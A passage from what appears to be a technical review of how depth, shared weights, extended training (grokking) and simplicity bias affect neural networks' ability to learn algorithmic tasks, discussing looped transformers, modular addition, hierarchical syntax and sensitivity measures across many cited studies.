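| 30 separate | 77.8% | 97.2% |
| 6, applied 5 times | 93.6% | 98.0% |

Here the ordinary transformers improved as they went from six layers to 30. This is consistent with the result from 1,000 puzzles, because the extra layers also increased the effective depth, which the Tiny Recursive Model comparison kept nearly constant. The comparison here with equal effective depth is between 30 separate layers and six layers applied five times. With five filling steps, the looped model was almost 16 points better, despite having 10.8 million parameters to the other model's 53.1 million.

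Overfitting to a tiny training set is unlikely to explain that difference. Shared weights may also make training easier, but Carballo-Castro and colleagues gave the looped model another advantage by applying the training loss to its prediction after every repetition, which gave the early repetitions a direct signal. They also gave the model a marker of which repetition it was on. A fairer test would also train the 30-layer model to predict the solution after every sixth layer.

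In the same study, networks were trained on 100,000 examples to combine four numbers to reach a target. With 20 filling steps, networks with 15 separate layers reached the target 69.4 per cent of the time, and those with 30 layers 69.6 per cent. A three-layer block scored 70.2 per cent when applied five times and 74.4 per cent when applied ten times. Doubling the depth made a clear difference only when the same layers were reused, which is hard to explain by effective depth alone.

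### Running extra repetitions after training

A looped network can also run for more rounds than it did in training because it reuses the same layers, whereas an ordinary network has no further layers to apply. Glass and colleagues trained their model with up to 16 rounds per puzzle, and its accuracy rose from 91.2 to 96.7 per cent when they allowed it 64 rounds at test time.

Extra repetitions can also help with inputs that need more steps than the training examples did. Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, compared a single repeated layer with ordinary transformers on deciding whether one node of a graph can be reached from another, evaluating nested logical expressions, and combining relations described in text. On graphs, the repeated layer handled longer paths than those in training, whereas the ordinary networks barely did. On the other two tasks, it came within two points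 of ordinary networks with 4 to 6.4 times as many parameters. The clear advantage appeared only on graphs, where a mask restricted attention to neighbouring nodes, so that each pass corresponded to one step along an edge.

The design of the loop matters here too. Without the gate that blends each new state with the previous one, Chen's accuracy on harder graphs ranged from 62 to 76 per cent depending on the random seed. Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, gives a reason why some loops cannot extrapolate. If a loop is to run for any number of passes, it should settle on a state h that further passes leave unchanged. In a plain loop such a state satisfies

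$$h = f_\theta(h),$$

an equation in which the input does not appear. The input can only determine which of the available resting states the network ends up in. If every pass receives the input x again, the condition becomes h = f_θ(h, x), and the resting state can vary with the input itself.

Labovich trained one-layer loops to compute running sums over strings of 32 bits and tested them on strings of 512. Every version that received the input only once scored zero on the long strings. The theory applies only to loops that run until they settle, so it does not rule out plain loops with a small fixed number of passes, such as those in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*.

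### Reusing one rule for inputs of different lengths

None of these experiments measures how many examples a network needs. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) measures this for recurrent networks, which read their input one token at a time and apply the same update to their internal state after each token. A recurrent network therefore repeats a rule along the sequence, while a looped transformer repeats one through its depth. The paper compares two types of single-layer recurrent network with an ordinary six-layer transformer.

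The main task was to add a list of numbers modulo m. For each setting, the researchers searched for the smallest training set from which at least one of 15 runs (three learning rates with five seeds each) reached almost zero loss on new lists. The table shows the results for addition modulo 5 when the training data contained only final answers. An LSTM is a recurrent network with gates that control what it remembers. In a dense state-space model, each input selects a matrix that multiplies the state.

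| Network | Examples needed, every list has 5 numbers | Examples needed, lists have 2 to 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Six-layer transformer | 1,100 | 2,600 |
| LSTM | 2,000 | 387 |
| Dense state-space model | 323 | 118 |

When all lists had the same length, the transformer needed fewer examples than the LSTM. Mixing in shorter lists made the task much easier for both recurrent networks, presumably because adding one more number is the same operation at every length. But the transformer needed more than twice as many examples with mixed lengths as with a single length, or about two thirds of the 3,900 possible lists of two to five numbers.

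A lack of layers probably doesn't explain the result, since adding five numbers takes at most four additions and the transformer had six layers. Size can't explain it either, at least for the LSTM, because by the standard formulas the LSTM and the transformer each have about 4.7 million parameters in their main layers. The results thus suggest that reusing one rule improved data efficiency in a way that six separate layers did not.

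The gap widened with longer lists. For addition modulo 2 with lists of up to ten numbers, the transformer needed 549 examples and the LSTM needed 21. With up to 20 numbers, the LSTM needed 64, and the transformer did not learn the task even from the largest training set. At that length, though, the recurrent networks also carry out more successive steps than the transformer has layers, so they differ from it in the number of steps as well as in weight sharing.

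To measure reuse more directly, Ebrahimi and colleagues defined a sharing factor,

$$\kappa=\frac{\sum_{n=2}^{L}N_n}{N_{\text{joint}}},$$

where N_n is the number of examples needed to learn lists of length n alone, and N_joint is the number needed to learn all lengths up to L together. If a network learns one rule and uses it at every length, κ should be well above 1. For the recurrent networks it was, provided that the training data had a suitable format. For the transformer it was about 1 or lower in every format.

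The transformer's lowest value, 0.28, came from its most data-efficient format, in which it wrote out every partial sum after reading the list. Learning all lengths together took about 3.6 times as many examples as learning each length with a separate network. This is a surprising exception to the idea that repetition leads to a shared rule, because a transformer that writes its steps also reuses the same weights for each one. Saunshi and colleagues proved that a looped transformer can imitate this step-by-step writing. One possible reason for the exception is that the distance between the written sums and the next number to add changes with the length of the list. The transformer may therefore learn where to look separately for each length, even though the addition stays the same.

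Writing out the steps still helped the transformer a great deal. For addition modulo 5 with up to 20 numbers, it needed about 1,700 examples in this format, compared with 68,100 for the LSTM. A recurrent network must store the whole list before it starts writing, while a transformer can access the list as it writes. An architecture that reuses one rule therefore does not always need less data.

### What comes from extra steps and what from shared weights

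On the synthetic tasks, repeating one layer matched using separate layers, so nearly all the benefit of depth came from the extra steps rather than the extra parameters. The Sudoku results support this for a small training set of 1,000 puzzles, up to an effective depth of about 42, but they come from a network without attention.

Sharing weights gave a further benefit on some tasks, including the language-model primitives, Sudoku and addition over mixed lengths. Where the effective depth was equal, depth cannot explain this benefit. However, the benefit depends on the details of the loop, and looped language models stored fewer facts. Sharing makes the same knowledge available at several steps, as the multi-hop experiments showed for stored facts, but a network with shared weights can still memorise.

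The four-layer network in the 1,000-sequence pointer experiment may have failed at three hops because its look-ups started one layer too late. Repeating a single layer could test this, because the heads that copy the preceding letter and follow the pointer would be present in every pass. Once the network had learned both operations, it could copy in the first pass and follow one hop in each of the next three. If late look-ups were the problem, four passes should succeed where four separate layers failed. If four passes also failed but six succeeded, the extra passes would be helping in some way other than leaving room for late look-ups. Extra parameters could not be the reason, because both loops would reuse one layer and so have the same number of parameters.

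## Training long past a perfect fit

A network that fits its training set but does badly on new inputs may still learn the underlying rule if training continues. Researchers call this grokking. It complicates comparisons between depths, because a network that seems to fail at one depth may only need more training steps than the experimenter allowed.

### An addition table with most of its entries missing

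The usual example is addition modulo a prime number. Addition modulo 97 gives the remainder after dividing the ordinary sum by 97, so 60 + 50 makes 13. The addition table has 97 × 97 = 9,409 entries. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained networks on a fixed 20 per cent of these entries (1,882) and tested them on the other 7,527. One two-layer network reached 100 per cent training accuracy by step 1,000. Its test accuracy stayed at about 20 per cent for thousands of steps, then rose sharply and passed 99 per cent at step 33,000.

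A random guess among 97 answers would be right only 1 per cent of the time, so the 20 per cent accuracy that Manir and Rupa describe as near chance is more likely to come from memorisation. This network adds the vectors for the two numbers before its first layer, so 60 + 50 and 50 + 60 give it the same input, and about a fifth of the test entries appear in the training set with the two numbers swapped.

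A common account of the delay involves weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Memorising the table takes larger weights than computing it. Once the training loss is close to zero, little holds the large weights in place, and they shrink until the network reaches the general solution. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) turns this into a formula,

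$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{1}{2\gamma}\,\ln\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_{\text{post}}},$$

where V_mem and V_post are the sums of the squared weights after memorising and after generalising, and γ is the rate at which the weights shrink. Over 49 transformer runs with seven different moduli, the predicted and measured delays had a correlation of 0.91. For modulus 53, the formula gives 1,679 steps and the measured average was 2,086.

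The formula is incomplete, however. Manir and Rupa trained a one-layer transformer with the same learning rate and weight decay, and its delays ranged from 30,000 to 76,000 steps. At those settings, weight decay alone would halve a weight about every 700 steps. Most of the delay must therefore have another cause, perhaps the small share of the table that the network saw.

Grokking does not require depth. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, produced it in linear regression, which has no stacked layers. They needed rather special conditions, with two training points, three irrelevant inputs and starting weights that favoured those inputs. The effect disappeared without a penalty on large weights.

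The length of training can change the result of a comparison between depths. If one depth generalises at step 30,000 and another at step 60,000, only the first succeeds when training stops at 40,000 steps, but both succeed when it stops at 100,000. Sanford and colleagues stopped training all their pointer networks at 100,000 steps, so the four-layer network that failed at three hops might have succeeded with more training.

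### Feed-forward networks with two, four and eight layers

Manir and Rupa compared feed-forward networks without attention at three depths on the addition table, with five seeds per depth and a limit of 400,000 steps. The eight-layer networks have skip connections, which add a block's input to its output so that information can bypass the block.

| | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers, skip connections |
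|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that generalised | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Delays in those runs (steps) | 20,000; 26,000; 32,000; 210,000 | – | 24,000; 28,000; 48,000 |
| Mean delay | 72,000 | – | 33,333 |
| Standard deviation | 85,536 | – | 12,858 |

A single slow two-layer run makes the eight-layer network look about twice as fast on average. Without that run, the two-layer mean would be 26,000 steps. The means also leave out runs that never generalised, and the eight-layer network had more of them. Counting the runs that had passed 99 per cent test accuracy by a given step avoids both problems.

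| Training stopped at step | 2 layers | 8 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 30,000 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 40,000 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 100,000 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 400,000 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

At every step, at least as many two-layer networks as eight-layer networks had generalised, but five runs are too few to rank the two depths. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) bases every claim on at least ten seeds. With that many seeds, three effects that had looked clear in single runs turned out to be due to the choice of seed.

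The eight-layer networks also differed in ways other than depth. They were twice as wide (512 against 256), normalised the input to each block, and had two weight matrices per block instead of one.

Manir and Rupa conclude that deeper networks need this kind of stabilisation, and suggest that the four-layer networks were stuck in a memorising solution. Their other results don't fit these claims well. They list no step at which any of the five four-layer runs reached 99 per cent training accuracy, and they later say that the weight decay in this configuration was too strong for the network to memorise the table. At other settings, four-layer networks without skip connections did well.

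| Width | Learning rate | Weight decay | Four-layer runs that generalised | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0 of 5 | – |
| 512 | 0.03 | 0.0005 | 5 of 5 | 45,600 |
| 512 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 5 of 5 | 26,800 |
| 512 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0 of 3 | – |

So four layers were not too many, even without skip connections. With the best weight decay, the four-layer networks generalised more reliably than the two- or eight-layer ones, although Manir and Rupa did not tune it for the other two depths.

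The same weight decay may weaken a deeper network more because the effects of its layers multiply. Shrinking two matrices by 10 per cent each reduces their combined effect by 19 per cent, and shrinking four reduces it by 34 per cent. Skip connections lessen this reduction because part of the signal bypasses the matrices. Ordinary transformers have skip connections around every layer, so the four-layer failure is weak evidence of how they would behave.

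### A delay that grows with depth

Earlier work on feed-forward networks found that deeper ones generalised later. Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi (2024), in *Deep Grokking*, trained networks with 4, 8 and 12 layers, all 400 units wide, to recognise handwritten digits, which is not an algorithmic task. With 5,000 training images, training and test accuracy both rose later in the deeper networks. With 7,000 images, the four-layer network generalised without notable delay, while the test accuracy of the two deeper networks rose in two stages, the second a sharp jump late in training. Both stages came later in the 12-layer network than in the eight-layer one, and its test accuracy after the first stage was lower.

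To produce grokking on this task, Fan and colleagues made all the starting weights eight times larger than usual. Leaving aside constant terms, this multiplies the starting output by 8⁴ (about 4,100) in a four-layer network and by 8¹² (about 69 billion) in a 12-layer one. Training had much more to correct in the deeper networks before they could fit anything, so the delay may come from the enlarged starting weights rather than from depth itself.

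The experiment is also evidence that the size of the weights alone doesn't explain grokking. When Fan and colleagues trained networks of the same depth on training sets of two sizes, the total size of the weights changed in nearly the same way, but the networks generalised differently. The rank of a layer's outputs, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary, was a better indicator of generalisation. The rank fell as the networks generalised, and in the two-stage runs it fell, rose and fell again.

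### Transformers on number sequences

For transformers, the most direct comparison of depths comes from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*. They extended modular addition to sequences in which each number depends on the previous two:

$$q_t = a_1 q_{t-1} + a_2 q_{t-2} \pmod{127}.$$

If both coefficients are 1, a sequence can run 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. With coefficients 2 and 3, the same first two numbers give 1, 2, 7, 20, 61, 55. In one version of the task, the network sees only the numbers and must work out which of several rules they follow. In another, a tag before each number names the rule. The researchers could also mask some of the numbers.

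One-layer transformers took substantially longer to generalise than two-layer ones. This held for three unlabelled rules, for a single rule with up to four numbers masked in a row, and for two tagged rules with single numbers masked. A one-layer network trained on two unlabelled rules still continued at least 99.5 per cent of test sequences correctly, even when only the last few numbers followed a rule.

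One-layer and two-layer networks seem to handle the rules differently. In two-layer networks, a linear classifier could identify which of two rules applied from the feed-forward part of the second layer, with at least 97.8 per cent accuracy. In one-layer networks, it did no better than guessing. It is unclear how a single layer manages without a linearly readable representation of the rule. Adding a second layer of the same width also doubles the number of parameters in the layers, so the difference in speed may not be due to depth alone.

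The case for depth is stronger in a harder version with two unlabelled rules and masked numbers. At a width of 1,024, networks with two and four layers failed and one with six succeeded. A two-layer network with a width of 4,096 also failed, although its layers had about five times as many parameters in total as those of the six-layer network. With four unlabelled rules and no masking, networks with two and 12 layers both reached high training accuracy but stayed near chance on new sequences.

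On plain modular arithmetic, the evidence that a second layer helps is weaker. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) reports that its theory of how the delay depends on weight decay and the modulus also fits one-layer transformers, tested with 12 seeds per setting. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), a two-layer model generalised almost perfectly, while a one-layer model levelled off at about 94 per cent. However, the one-layer model also had an extra feed-forward step before its attention, so the two differed in more than depth.

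### Training data that fit two rules

In these examples, long training replaces memorised answers with a rule. It can also replace one rule with another. If each number in a sequence is the sum of the previous three, the sequence also obeys

$$q_t = 2q_{t-1} - q_{t-4},$$

which uses only two earlier numbers. Chen and colleagues found that two-layer networks often learned shortcuts of this kind, and for some rules they learned the shortcut first and the original rule later.

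Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, studied a similar change with English sentences, and varied the depth. In one task, the network turns a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "has", to the front. These invented sentences show why the training data leave the rule open:

| | Statement | Move the first auxiliary | Move the main auxiliary |
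|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The dog has chased the cat that hasn't eaten. | Has the dog chased the cat that hasn't eaten? | Has the dog chased the cat that hasn't eaten? |
| Test | The dog that hasn't eaten has barked. | Hasn't the dog that eaten has barked? | Has the dog that hasn't eaten barked? |

Moving the first auxiliary is a linear rule, which depends only on word order, while moving the main auxiliary is a hierarchical rule, which depends on which clause each word belongs to. Both rules fit the training questions perfectly, but only the hierarchical rule gives the right answers on the out-of-distribution test. In a second task, the network has to put a sentence into the present tense, where the verb can agree with its subject (the hierarchical rule) or with the nearest noun (the linear rule). In a third, it has to close nested brackets.

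Murty and colleagues trained transformers with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers for 300,000 steps, using ten seeds per depth and 100,000 examples for each sentence task. Accuracy on sentences like the training ones soon levelled off, but accuracy on the test sentences kept rising for much longer. At the best depth, average test accuracy was below 40 per cent on questions and below 50 per cent on tenses at that first plateau, and close to 90 and 80 per cent by the end of training. Earlier studies that stopped at the plateau had concluded that ordinary transformers could not learn the hierarchical rule.

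For each depth, Murty and colleagues counted the runs whose test accuracy passed 80 per cent at any point. On both sentence tasks, most runs at an intermediate depth did so, but few or none of the runs with the shallowest and deepest networks did. Incomplete training does not seem to be the reason, at least on the question task, where all depths reached about the same training loss and the loss was flat from about step 10,000. The size of the weights did not distinguish the successful depths from the others, but how closely a network's internal computation resembled a tree of nested phrases did. This resemblance was strongest at the best depth.

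The researchers kept the width at 512, so the ten-layer networks had five times as many parameters in their layers as the two-layer ones, and either size or depth could have caused the harm. They also did not vary the size of the training set, so their curve doesn't show which depth would do best with only 1,000 examples.

### Later experiments with more seeds

Which rule the networks learned depended heavily on the training data. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, repeated the question task with six-layer networks and 50 seeds. Besides questions, the original training set contains statements that the network only has to copy, and some of these have a clause in the middle, as in "The dog that hasn't eaten has barked." When they left out all such statements, none of the 50 networks learned the hierarchical rule, though all were perfect on in-distribution questions.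 When all the copied statements had a clause in the middle, the networks strongly favoured the hierarchical rule.

Qin and colleagues also found that test accuracy swung up and down in many runs, while accuracy on in-distribution questions stayed steady. A run can therefore pass 80 per cent and then fall back, and Murty and colleagues would still count it as a success. The training objective matters too. According to Qin and colleagues, *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) showed that transformers generalise hierarchically only when they train as language models, predicting each next word.

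Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, varied the depth of networks on the question task from three to six layers. They trained 80 seeds per configuration for 600,000 steps on data that mostly favoured the hierarchical rule. With three layers, test accuracies clustered around 70 per cent, so the networks applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most runs reached 100 per cent and some ended at 0, so the extra depth made networks commit to one rule, usually the hierarchical one.

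This agrees with the rising half of the curve that Murty and colleagues found, but the experiment stops at six layers, so it does not test the falling half. The claim that very deep transformers do worse on these tasks still rests mainly on ten seeds per depth.

Zhao and colleagues saw a similar split on an algorithmic task. They trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds for each size. One-layer networks failed at every width, despite perfect accuracy on in-distribution sums. Highly successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, and their share grew gradually at greater depths. An experimenter who trained only one network per depth could have seen a sudden jump at any of several depths, or none.

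### Failing to fit and failing to generalise

Depth sped up generalisation in some of these experiments and delayed or prevented it in others. For transformers, the best-supported benefit comes from the first few extra layers. A second layer shortened the delay on number sequences, and going from three layers to six made networks apply one grammatical rule consistently. The evidence that further layers do harm is weaker. The delay on handwritten digits occurred in networks without attention and with unusually large starting weights, and the decline at greater depths on English sentences still needs a larger test.

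Failure to fit the training data, the simplest kind of optimisation problem, explains the four-layer networks' results on the addition table and possibly much of the delay on digits. It does not explain why other networks fitted their data and still failed to generalise. Those networks may have had the wrong depth for the rule, or training may not have found weights that would have worked.

Chen and colleagues have good evidence for the second explanation on number sequences. They trained networks on two unlabelled rules and added another whenever test accuracy reached 95 per cent. Two-layer networks learned five rules this way and four-layer networks learned ten, whereas both two-layer and 12-layer networks had failed when trained on four rules from the start. Depth still helped, because four-layer networks needed fewer passes through the training data than two-layer networks to learn the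 same number of rules.

Changing the order of training also helped the four-layer network learn two unlabelled rules with masked numbers. It failed when it trained on everything at once for 1,200 passes through the data, but reached more than 98 per cent when it learned the rules one at a time, or first learned both without masking. Four layers were therefore enough for this task. The failed run may have been heading for the wrong solution or may just have needed more time.

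## Which functions deep random transformers favour

The inductive bias of neural networks is often explained as simplicity bias, a tendency to represent or learn simple functions. In most measurements on random networks, extra depth either makes the functions more complex or leaves them about as simple as before, though the result depends on what counts as simple. If depth did strengthen simplicity bias in transformers, extra layers could protect against memorising a small training set, because an arbitrary list of answers is rarely simple.

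### Four measures of simplicity

Sensitivity is the number of single changes to an input that would change the output, averaged over all inputs. For a function f of n bits,

$$s(f)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x}\#\{\,i : f(x)\neq f(x^{\oplus i})\,\},$$

where x^{⊕i} is the string x with bit i flipped. On three bits, parity (whether the number of ones is even) has a sensitivity of 3, because every flip changes the answer. Majority has a sensitivity of 1.5. At 000 and 111, no single flip changes the majority, while at each of the other six strings two flips do, and 6 × 2 / 8 = 1.5. Researchers often divide by the number of bits, which gives 1 for parity and 0.5 for majority. A function with random outputs averages 0.5 on this scale, whatever the length of the string.

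A second measure is polynomial degree. If bits take the values +1 and −1, every function of bits can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of products of its inputs.

| Function of three bits | As a polynomial | Highest degree | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same answer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy the first bit | x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃) | 3 | 1.5 |
| Parity | x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 3 |

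Sensitivity equals the average degree of the products, weighted by their squared coefficients. For majority, this average is 3 × ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 3 = 1.5. For continuous inputs, frequency replaces degree, and a simple function changes slowly.

Compressibility is how far a standard compression algorithm can shorten the function's outputs when they are written as one long sequence. Program length is the length of the shortest program that computes the function. No procedure can calculate program length in general, so researchers often use compressibility instead.

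A function can be simple by one of these measures and complex by another. Parity, for example, has the highest possible sensitivity, but a very short program computes it for strings of any length. A short program can also follow a chain of pointers.

Sensitivity can be extended to the invented task at the start, with lists of four numbers from 1 to 4, by replacing one number at a time with a random different one and adding up the chances that the answer changes. The shortcut, copying the last number, has a sensitivity of 1, and the correct rule, following the pointer, has a sensitivity of 1.5. A network that memorised a few lists and answered arbitrarily on all others would have a sensitivity of about 3. A preference for low sensitivity would therefore work against memorisation, but it would also favour the shortcut over the correct rule.

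### Random transformers and LSTMs

In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) gave transformers and recurrent networks random weights and, without training them, measured the sensitivity of the functions they computed. Each network took a string of bits, usually 20, and output one of two values. The researchers sampled between 75 and 1,000 networks of each design.

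They drew the weights in four ways. Two produced far larger weights than usual, either spread evenly between −10 and 10 or normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. The other two were common ways to set weights before training. With the large weights, most transformers had very low sensitivity, while LSTMs were much more sensitive, though still less so than random functions. With the common starting weights, both had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was only somewhat lower.

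Among 10 million small LSTMs with random weights, about one in 30,000 computed parity on five-bit strings, while none of 10 million random transformers did. Parity is one of about 4.3 billion functions of five bits, so choosing a function at random would almost never produce it.

Adding layers made high-sensitivity functions more likely when weights were drawn uniformly between −10 and 10. The increase was limited, and even 12-layer transformers favoured low-sensitivity functions much more strongly than one-layer recurrent networks did. Wider transformers computed less sensitive functions. A transformer made deeper and narrower to keep its parameter count fixed should therefore compute more sensitive functions, although Bhattamishra and colleagues did not test this.

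### Sensitivity after training

Random networks are informative about training only if training tends to find functions that random weights often produce. Some experiments test this directly by drawing random weights until a network fits its data. Bhattamishra and colleagues instead measured sensitivity during normal training. They randomly labelled 1,000 random 40-bit strings, then trained transformers and LSTMs with similar numbers of parameters until both fitted every label. No rule connected the strings to the labels, so a network's outputs on other strings could only reflect its inductive bias.

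The transformers and LSTMs both started with functions of low sensitivity and moved to more sensitive ones as they fitted more of the labels. The transformers ended with lower sensitivity than the LSTMs. This difference did not appear when both learned to classify film reviews as positive or negative, so it may not hold for all kinds of data.

They then turned to tasks with a rule to find. In sparse parity, the answer is the parity of a few bits in fixed but unknown positions. When four of 40 bits are relevant, the function's sensitivity is 4, or 0.1 after dividing by the length. Transformers trained on 30,000 examples generalised well. LSTMs fitted the same examples perfectly but did little better than chance on new strings. The researchers say that simplicity bias is "not a direct explanation" of the transformers' success, although the result looks like a benefit of it. When they inserted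 irrelevant tokens so that the strings varied in length, the two kinds of network did about equally well, even though the rule still depended on only a few bits.

In sparse parity experiments with limited data, extra depth sometimes hurt generalisation, which contradicts the pointer experiment. At some training set sizes between 5,000 and 10,000 examples, transformers with up to six layers generalised well, while those with more than eight overfitted in several runs. With 1,000 examples, transformers overfitted in every run. Depth would be expected to hurt if deeper transformers favour functions with higher sensitivity and the correct rule has low sensitivity. But the researchers mention the result only briefly, and they neither give the number of failures at each depth nor match the networks' parameter counts.

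### The components that produce the bias

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) asked which parts of a network make its functions simple when its weights are random. They mainly studied feed-forward networks with two inputs, so that they could evaluate each network on a 64 × 64 grid of points and display its function as a picture. They measured each function's frequency, polynomial degree and compressibility, and the three measures agreed closely on these networks.

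| Makes functions simpler | Little effect | Makes functions more complex |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and similar activation functions | Width | Other activation functions, such as tanh and sine |
| Small weights | Size of the constants added in each layer | Large weights |
| Layer normalisation | | More layers |
| Skip connections | | Multiplying internal values by one another |

An activation function is the non-linear step inside a feed-forward layer. ReLU, one of the most common, replaces negative numbers with zero. Networks with ReLU computed simple functions at every depth and weight size tested. With tanh or sine, complexity rose sharply as layers were added. Skip connections kept complexity low at every depth because part of the signal bypassed the non-linear steps.

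The ReLU result shows that depth need not weaken simplicity bias, but it does not apply directly to transformers. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU, and functions computed with GELU became slightly more complex with depth. Transformers also contain skip connections and layer normalisation, which favour simpler functions, and attention, which multiplies internal values together and favours more complex ones.

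Teney and colleagues tested GPT-2 with random weights. They started each network from one random token, had it generate 100 more by always choosing the most likely next token, and measured the sequence's complexity by how well it compressed. Averaged over 1,000 networks, the standard 12-layer design produced fairly simple sequences. Replacing GELU with ReLU made them simpler, while tanh and sine made them more complex. Changing the number of layers magnified these differences, so the effect of depth depended on the rest of the design. The test is rather indirect, because a network that repeats itself when fed its own output need not compute a simple function of other inputs.

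More important for algorithmic tasks, a strong simplicity bias can prevent generalisation. Teney and colleagues trained four-layer feed-forward networks to add a list of numbers and report whether the remainder after dividing by M was in the lower half of its range. A smaller M makes the answer switch more often as the sum grows, so the function has a higher frequency. Networks with ReLU learned the rule with M = 10, but with M = 7 and M = 4 they could fit all the training examples and still failed on new ones. Networks with some other activation functions learned all three versions after the researchers tuned a multiplier to make their random functions more complex. Other activation functions did not work even after tuning, so matching the complexity of the task was not enough by itself.

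Removing the bias altogether did not help either. In the same study, a network that gave every frequency equal weight could fit its training data, but its predictions on other inputs looked like noise.

### Depth and high-degree functions

*A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (Yang and Salman, 2019) contains the most relevant result on depth. The result applies to feed-forward networks that have no attention and are wide enough for formulas to describe their random functions exactly.

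Such a random function can be written as a polynomial with random coefficients. Every product of k inputs has a coefficient with the same expected square, μ_k, and d inputs form $\binom{d}{k}$ such products. The share of the function's variation that comes from degree k is therefore

$$\frac{\binom{d}{k}\,\mu_k}{\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{d}{i}\,\mu_i}.$$

Yang and Salman calculated this share for 128 inputs, degrees from 0 to 8 and networks with 1 to 128 hidden layers. They did this for networks with random weights and for a formula that approximates what very wide networks learn when all their weights are trained.

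The higher the degree k, the greater the depth at which its share was largest. This held for ReLU and, once odd and even degrees were separated, for erf, an S-shaped activation function, where the effect was much stronger. For both activation functions, each degree's share peaked at a finite depth and fell as more layers were added. If a larger share makes functions of that degree easier to learn, deeper networks should do better on complex functions, up to a point, and shallow networks should do better on simple ones.

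When Yang and Salman trained ReLU networks of different depths on polynomials of known degree, the depth with the lowest error on new inputs rose with the degree, as predicted. At the higher degrees, errors were large at every depth, so those runs showed little about the best depth. A larger share generally went with a lower error, but only loosely, and the researchers call the share a rough indicator.

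A weak form of simplicity bias holds at every depth. Yang and Salman proved that μ_k, the weight on each product of k inputs, never increases when k rises by two. A product of three inputs therefore never gets more weight than a single input. But 128 inputs form 341,376 products of three, which together can still account for more of the function than the 128 single inputs do.

Random networks can spread probability so evenly across functions that no useful preference remains. Among 10,000 random ReLU networks with two hidden layers and seven input bits, one function appeared more than 10 per cent of the time, and constant functions accounted for most of the variation. With erf activations and large weights, no function appeared twice. At 32 layers, the formulas for erf gave equal weight to every product of an odd number of inputs, so the network had no preference for simple functions among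 those it could produce.

Teney and colleagues found no effect of depth with ReLU, while Yang and Salman found a modest one. This difference may come from how they measured it. Yang and Salman followed each degree separately with 128 inputs, whereas Teney and colleagues averaged complexity over functions of two inputs, which could easily hide a small shift towards higher degrees. Both studies give reason to doubt that more layers strengthen simplicity bias.

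### Whether simplicity predicts the pointer results

Longer chains are more complex by two of the four measures. The simplest pointer is a bit a that selects one of two other bits, b or c. As a polynomial, the answer is

$$\tfrac12(b+c)+\tfrac12\,a(b-c),$$

which has degree 2. If a itself comes from an earlier look-up of the same kind, the degree rises to 3, and each further look-up adds one more. Sensitivity behaves similarly. In a long list of random pointers, changing any entry that the chain visits usually redirects it, so each extra hop adds about one to the sensitivity. Program length hardly changes, because the program only has to repeat the same step more times.

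This suggests that depth may have helped in the 1,000-sequence experiment by making complex functions easier to reach. If the result for wide feed-forward networks also held for transformers, the best depth would rise with the number of hops. Consistent with this, the six-layer network of Sanford and colleagues had its clearest advantage at three hops rather than two. A finite best depth would also be consistent with Murty and colleagues' finding that transformers of intermediate depth did best on English sentences.

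However, we would see the same pattern if extra layers simply left more room for successive look-ups, so these results cannot separate the two explanations. Sparse parity is a better test because it needs no chain of look-ups. A parity of four bits has degree 4, the same as three look-ups of the kind above. If depth helped with high degrees in general, deeper transformers should have done better on sparse parity with limited data, but some of them overfitted. This is thin evidence against an explanation based on degree.

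None of the pointer-following or fact-chaining experiments discussed earlier reports the sensitivity, degree or compressibility of the trained networks, and the studies of simplicity bias did not use those tasks. So there is no direct evidence that any of these measures predicts the advantage of deeper transformers on those tasks.

Researchers could make the missing measurement fairly easily by changing one letter at a time in new strings and counting how often the answers of the four-layer and six-layer networks change. They could then compare these counts with how often the correct three-hop answer changes. If the four-layer network had learned to follow only two hops, its answers should be less sensitive to these changes than the correct answers are. If it had memorised the training strings, its answers should probably be more sensitive, as those of overfitting LSTMs were on sparse functions.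 Repeating the count for random networks of each depth would show whether the difference existed before training.

### When the simpler function is wrong

In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) examined a case where a preference for low sensitivity prevents transformers from learning the correct function. They computed each training label from a clean string of bits, then randomly flipped some of the bits before showing the string to the network. They tested the network on clean strings, so it passed only if it had recovered the original function from the corrupted inputs.

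With enough noise, the best predictions for corrupted strings can come from a simpler function than the one that produced the labels. Suppose the label is 1 only when three bits are all 1, and each bit has a 30 per cent chance of being flipped. If the corrupted string is 111, the chance that the clean string was also 111 is 0.7³, or about 34 per cent. The best guess is therefore always 0, which has a sensitivity of 0, compared with 0.75 for the original function. At a flip rate of 10 per cent, the chance is 73 per cent, and the original function is still the best predictor.

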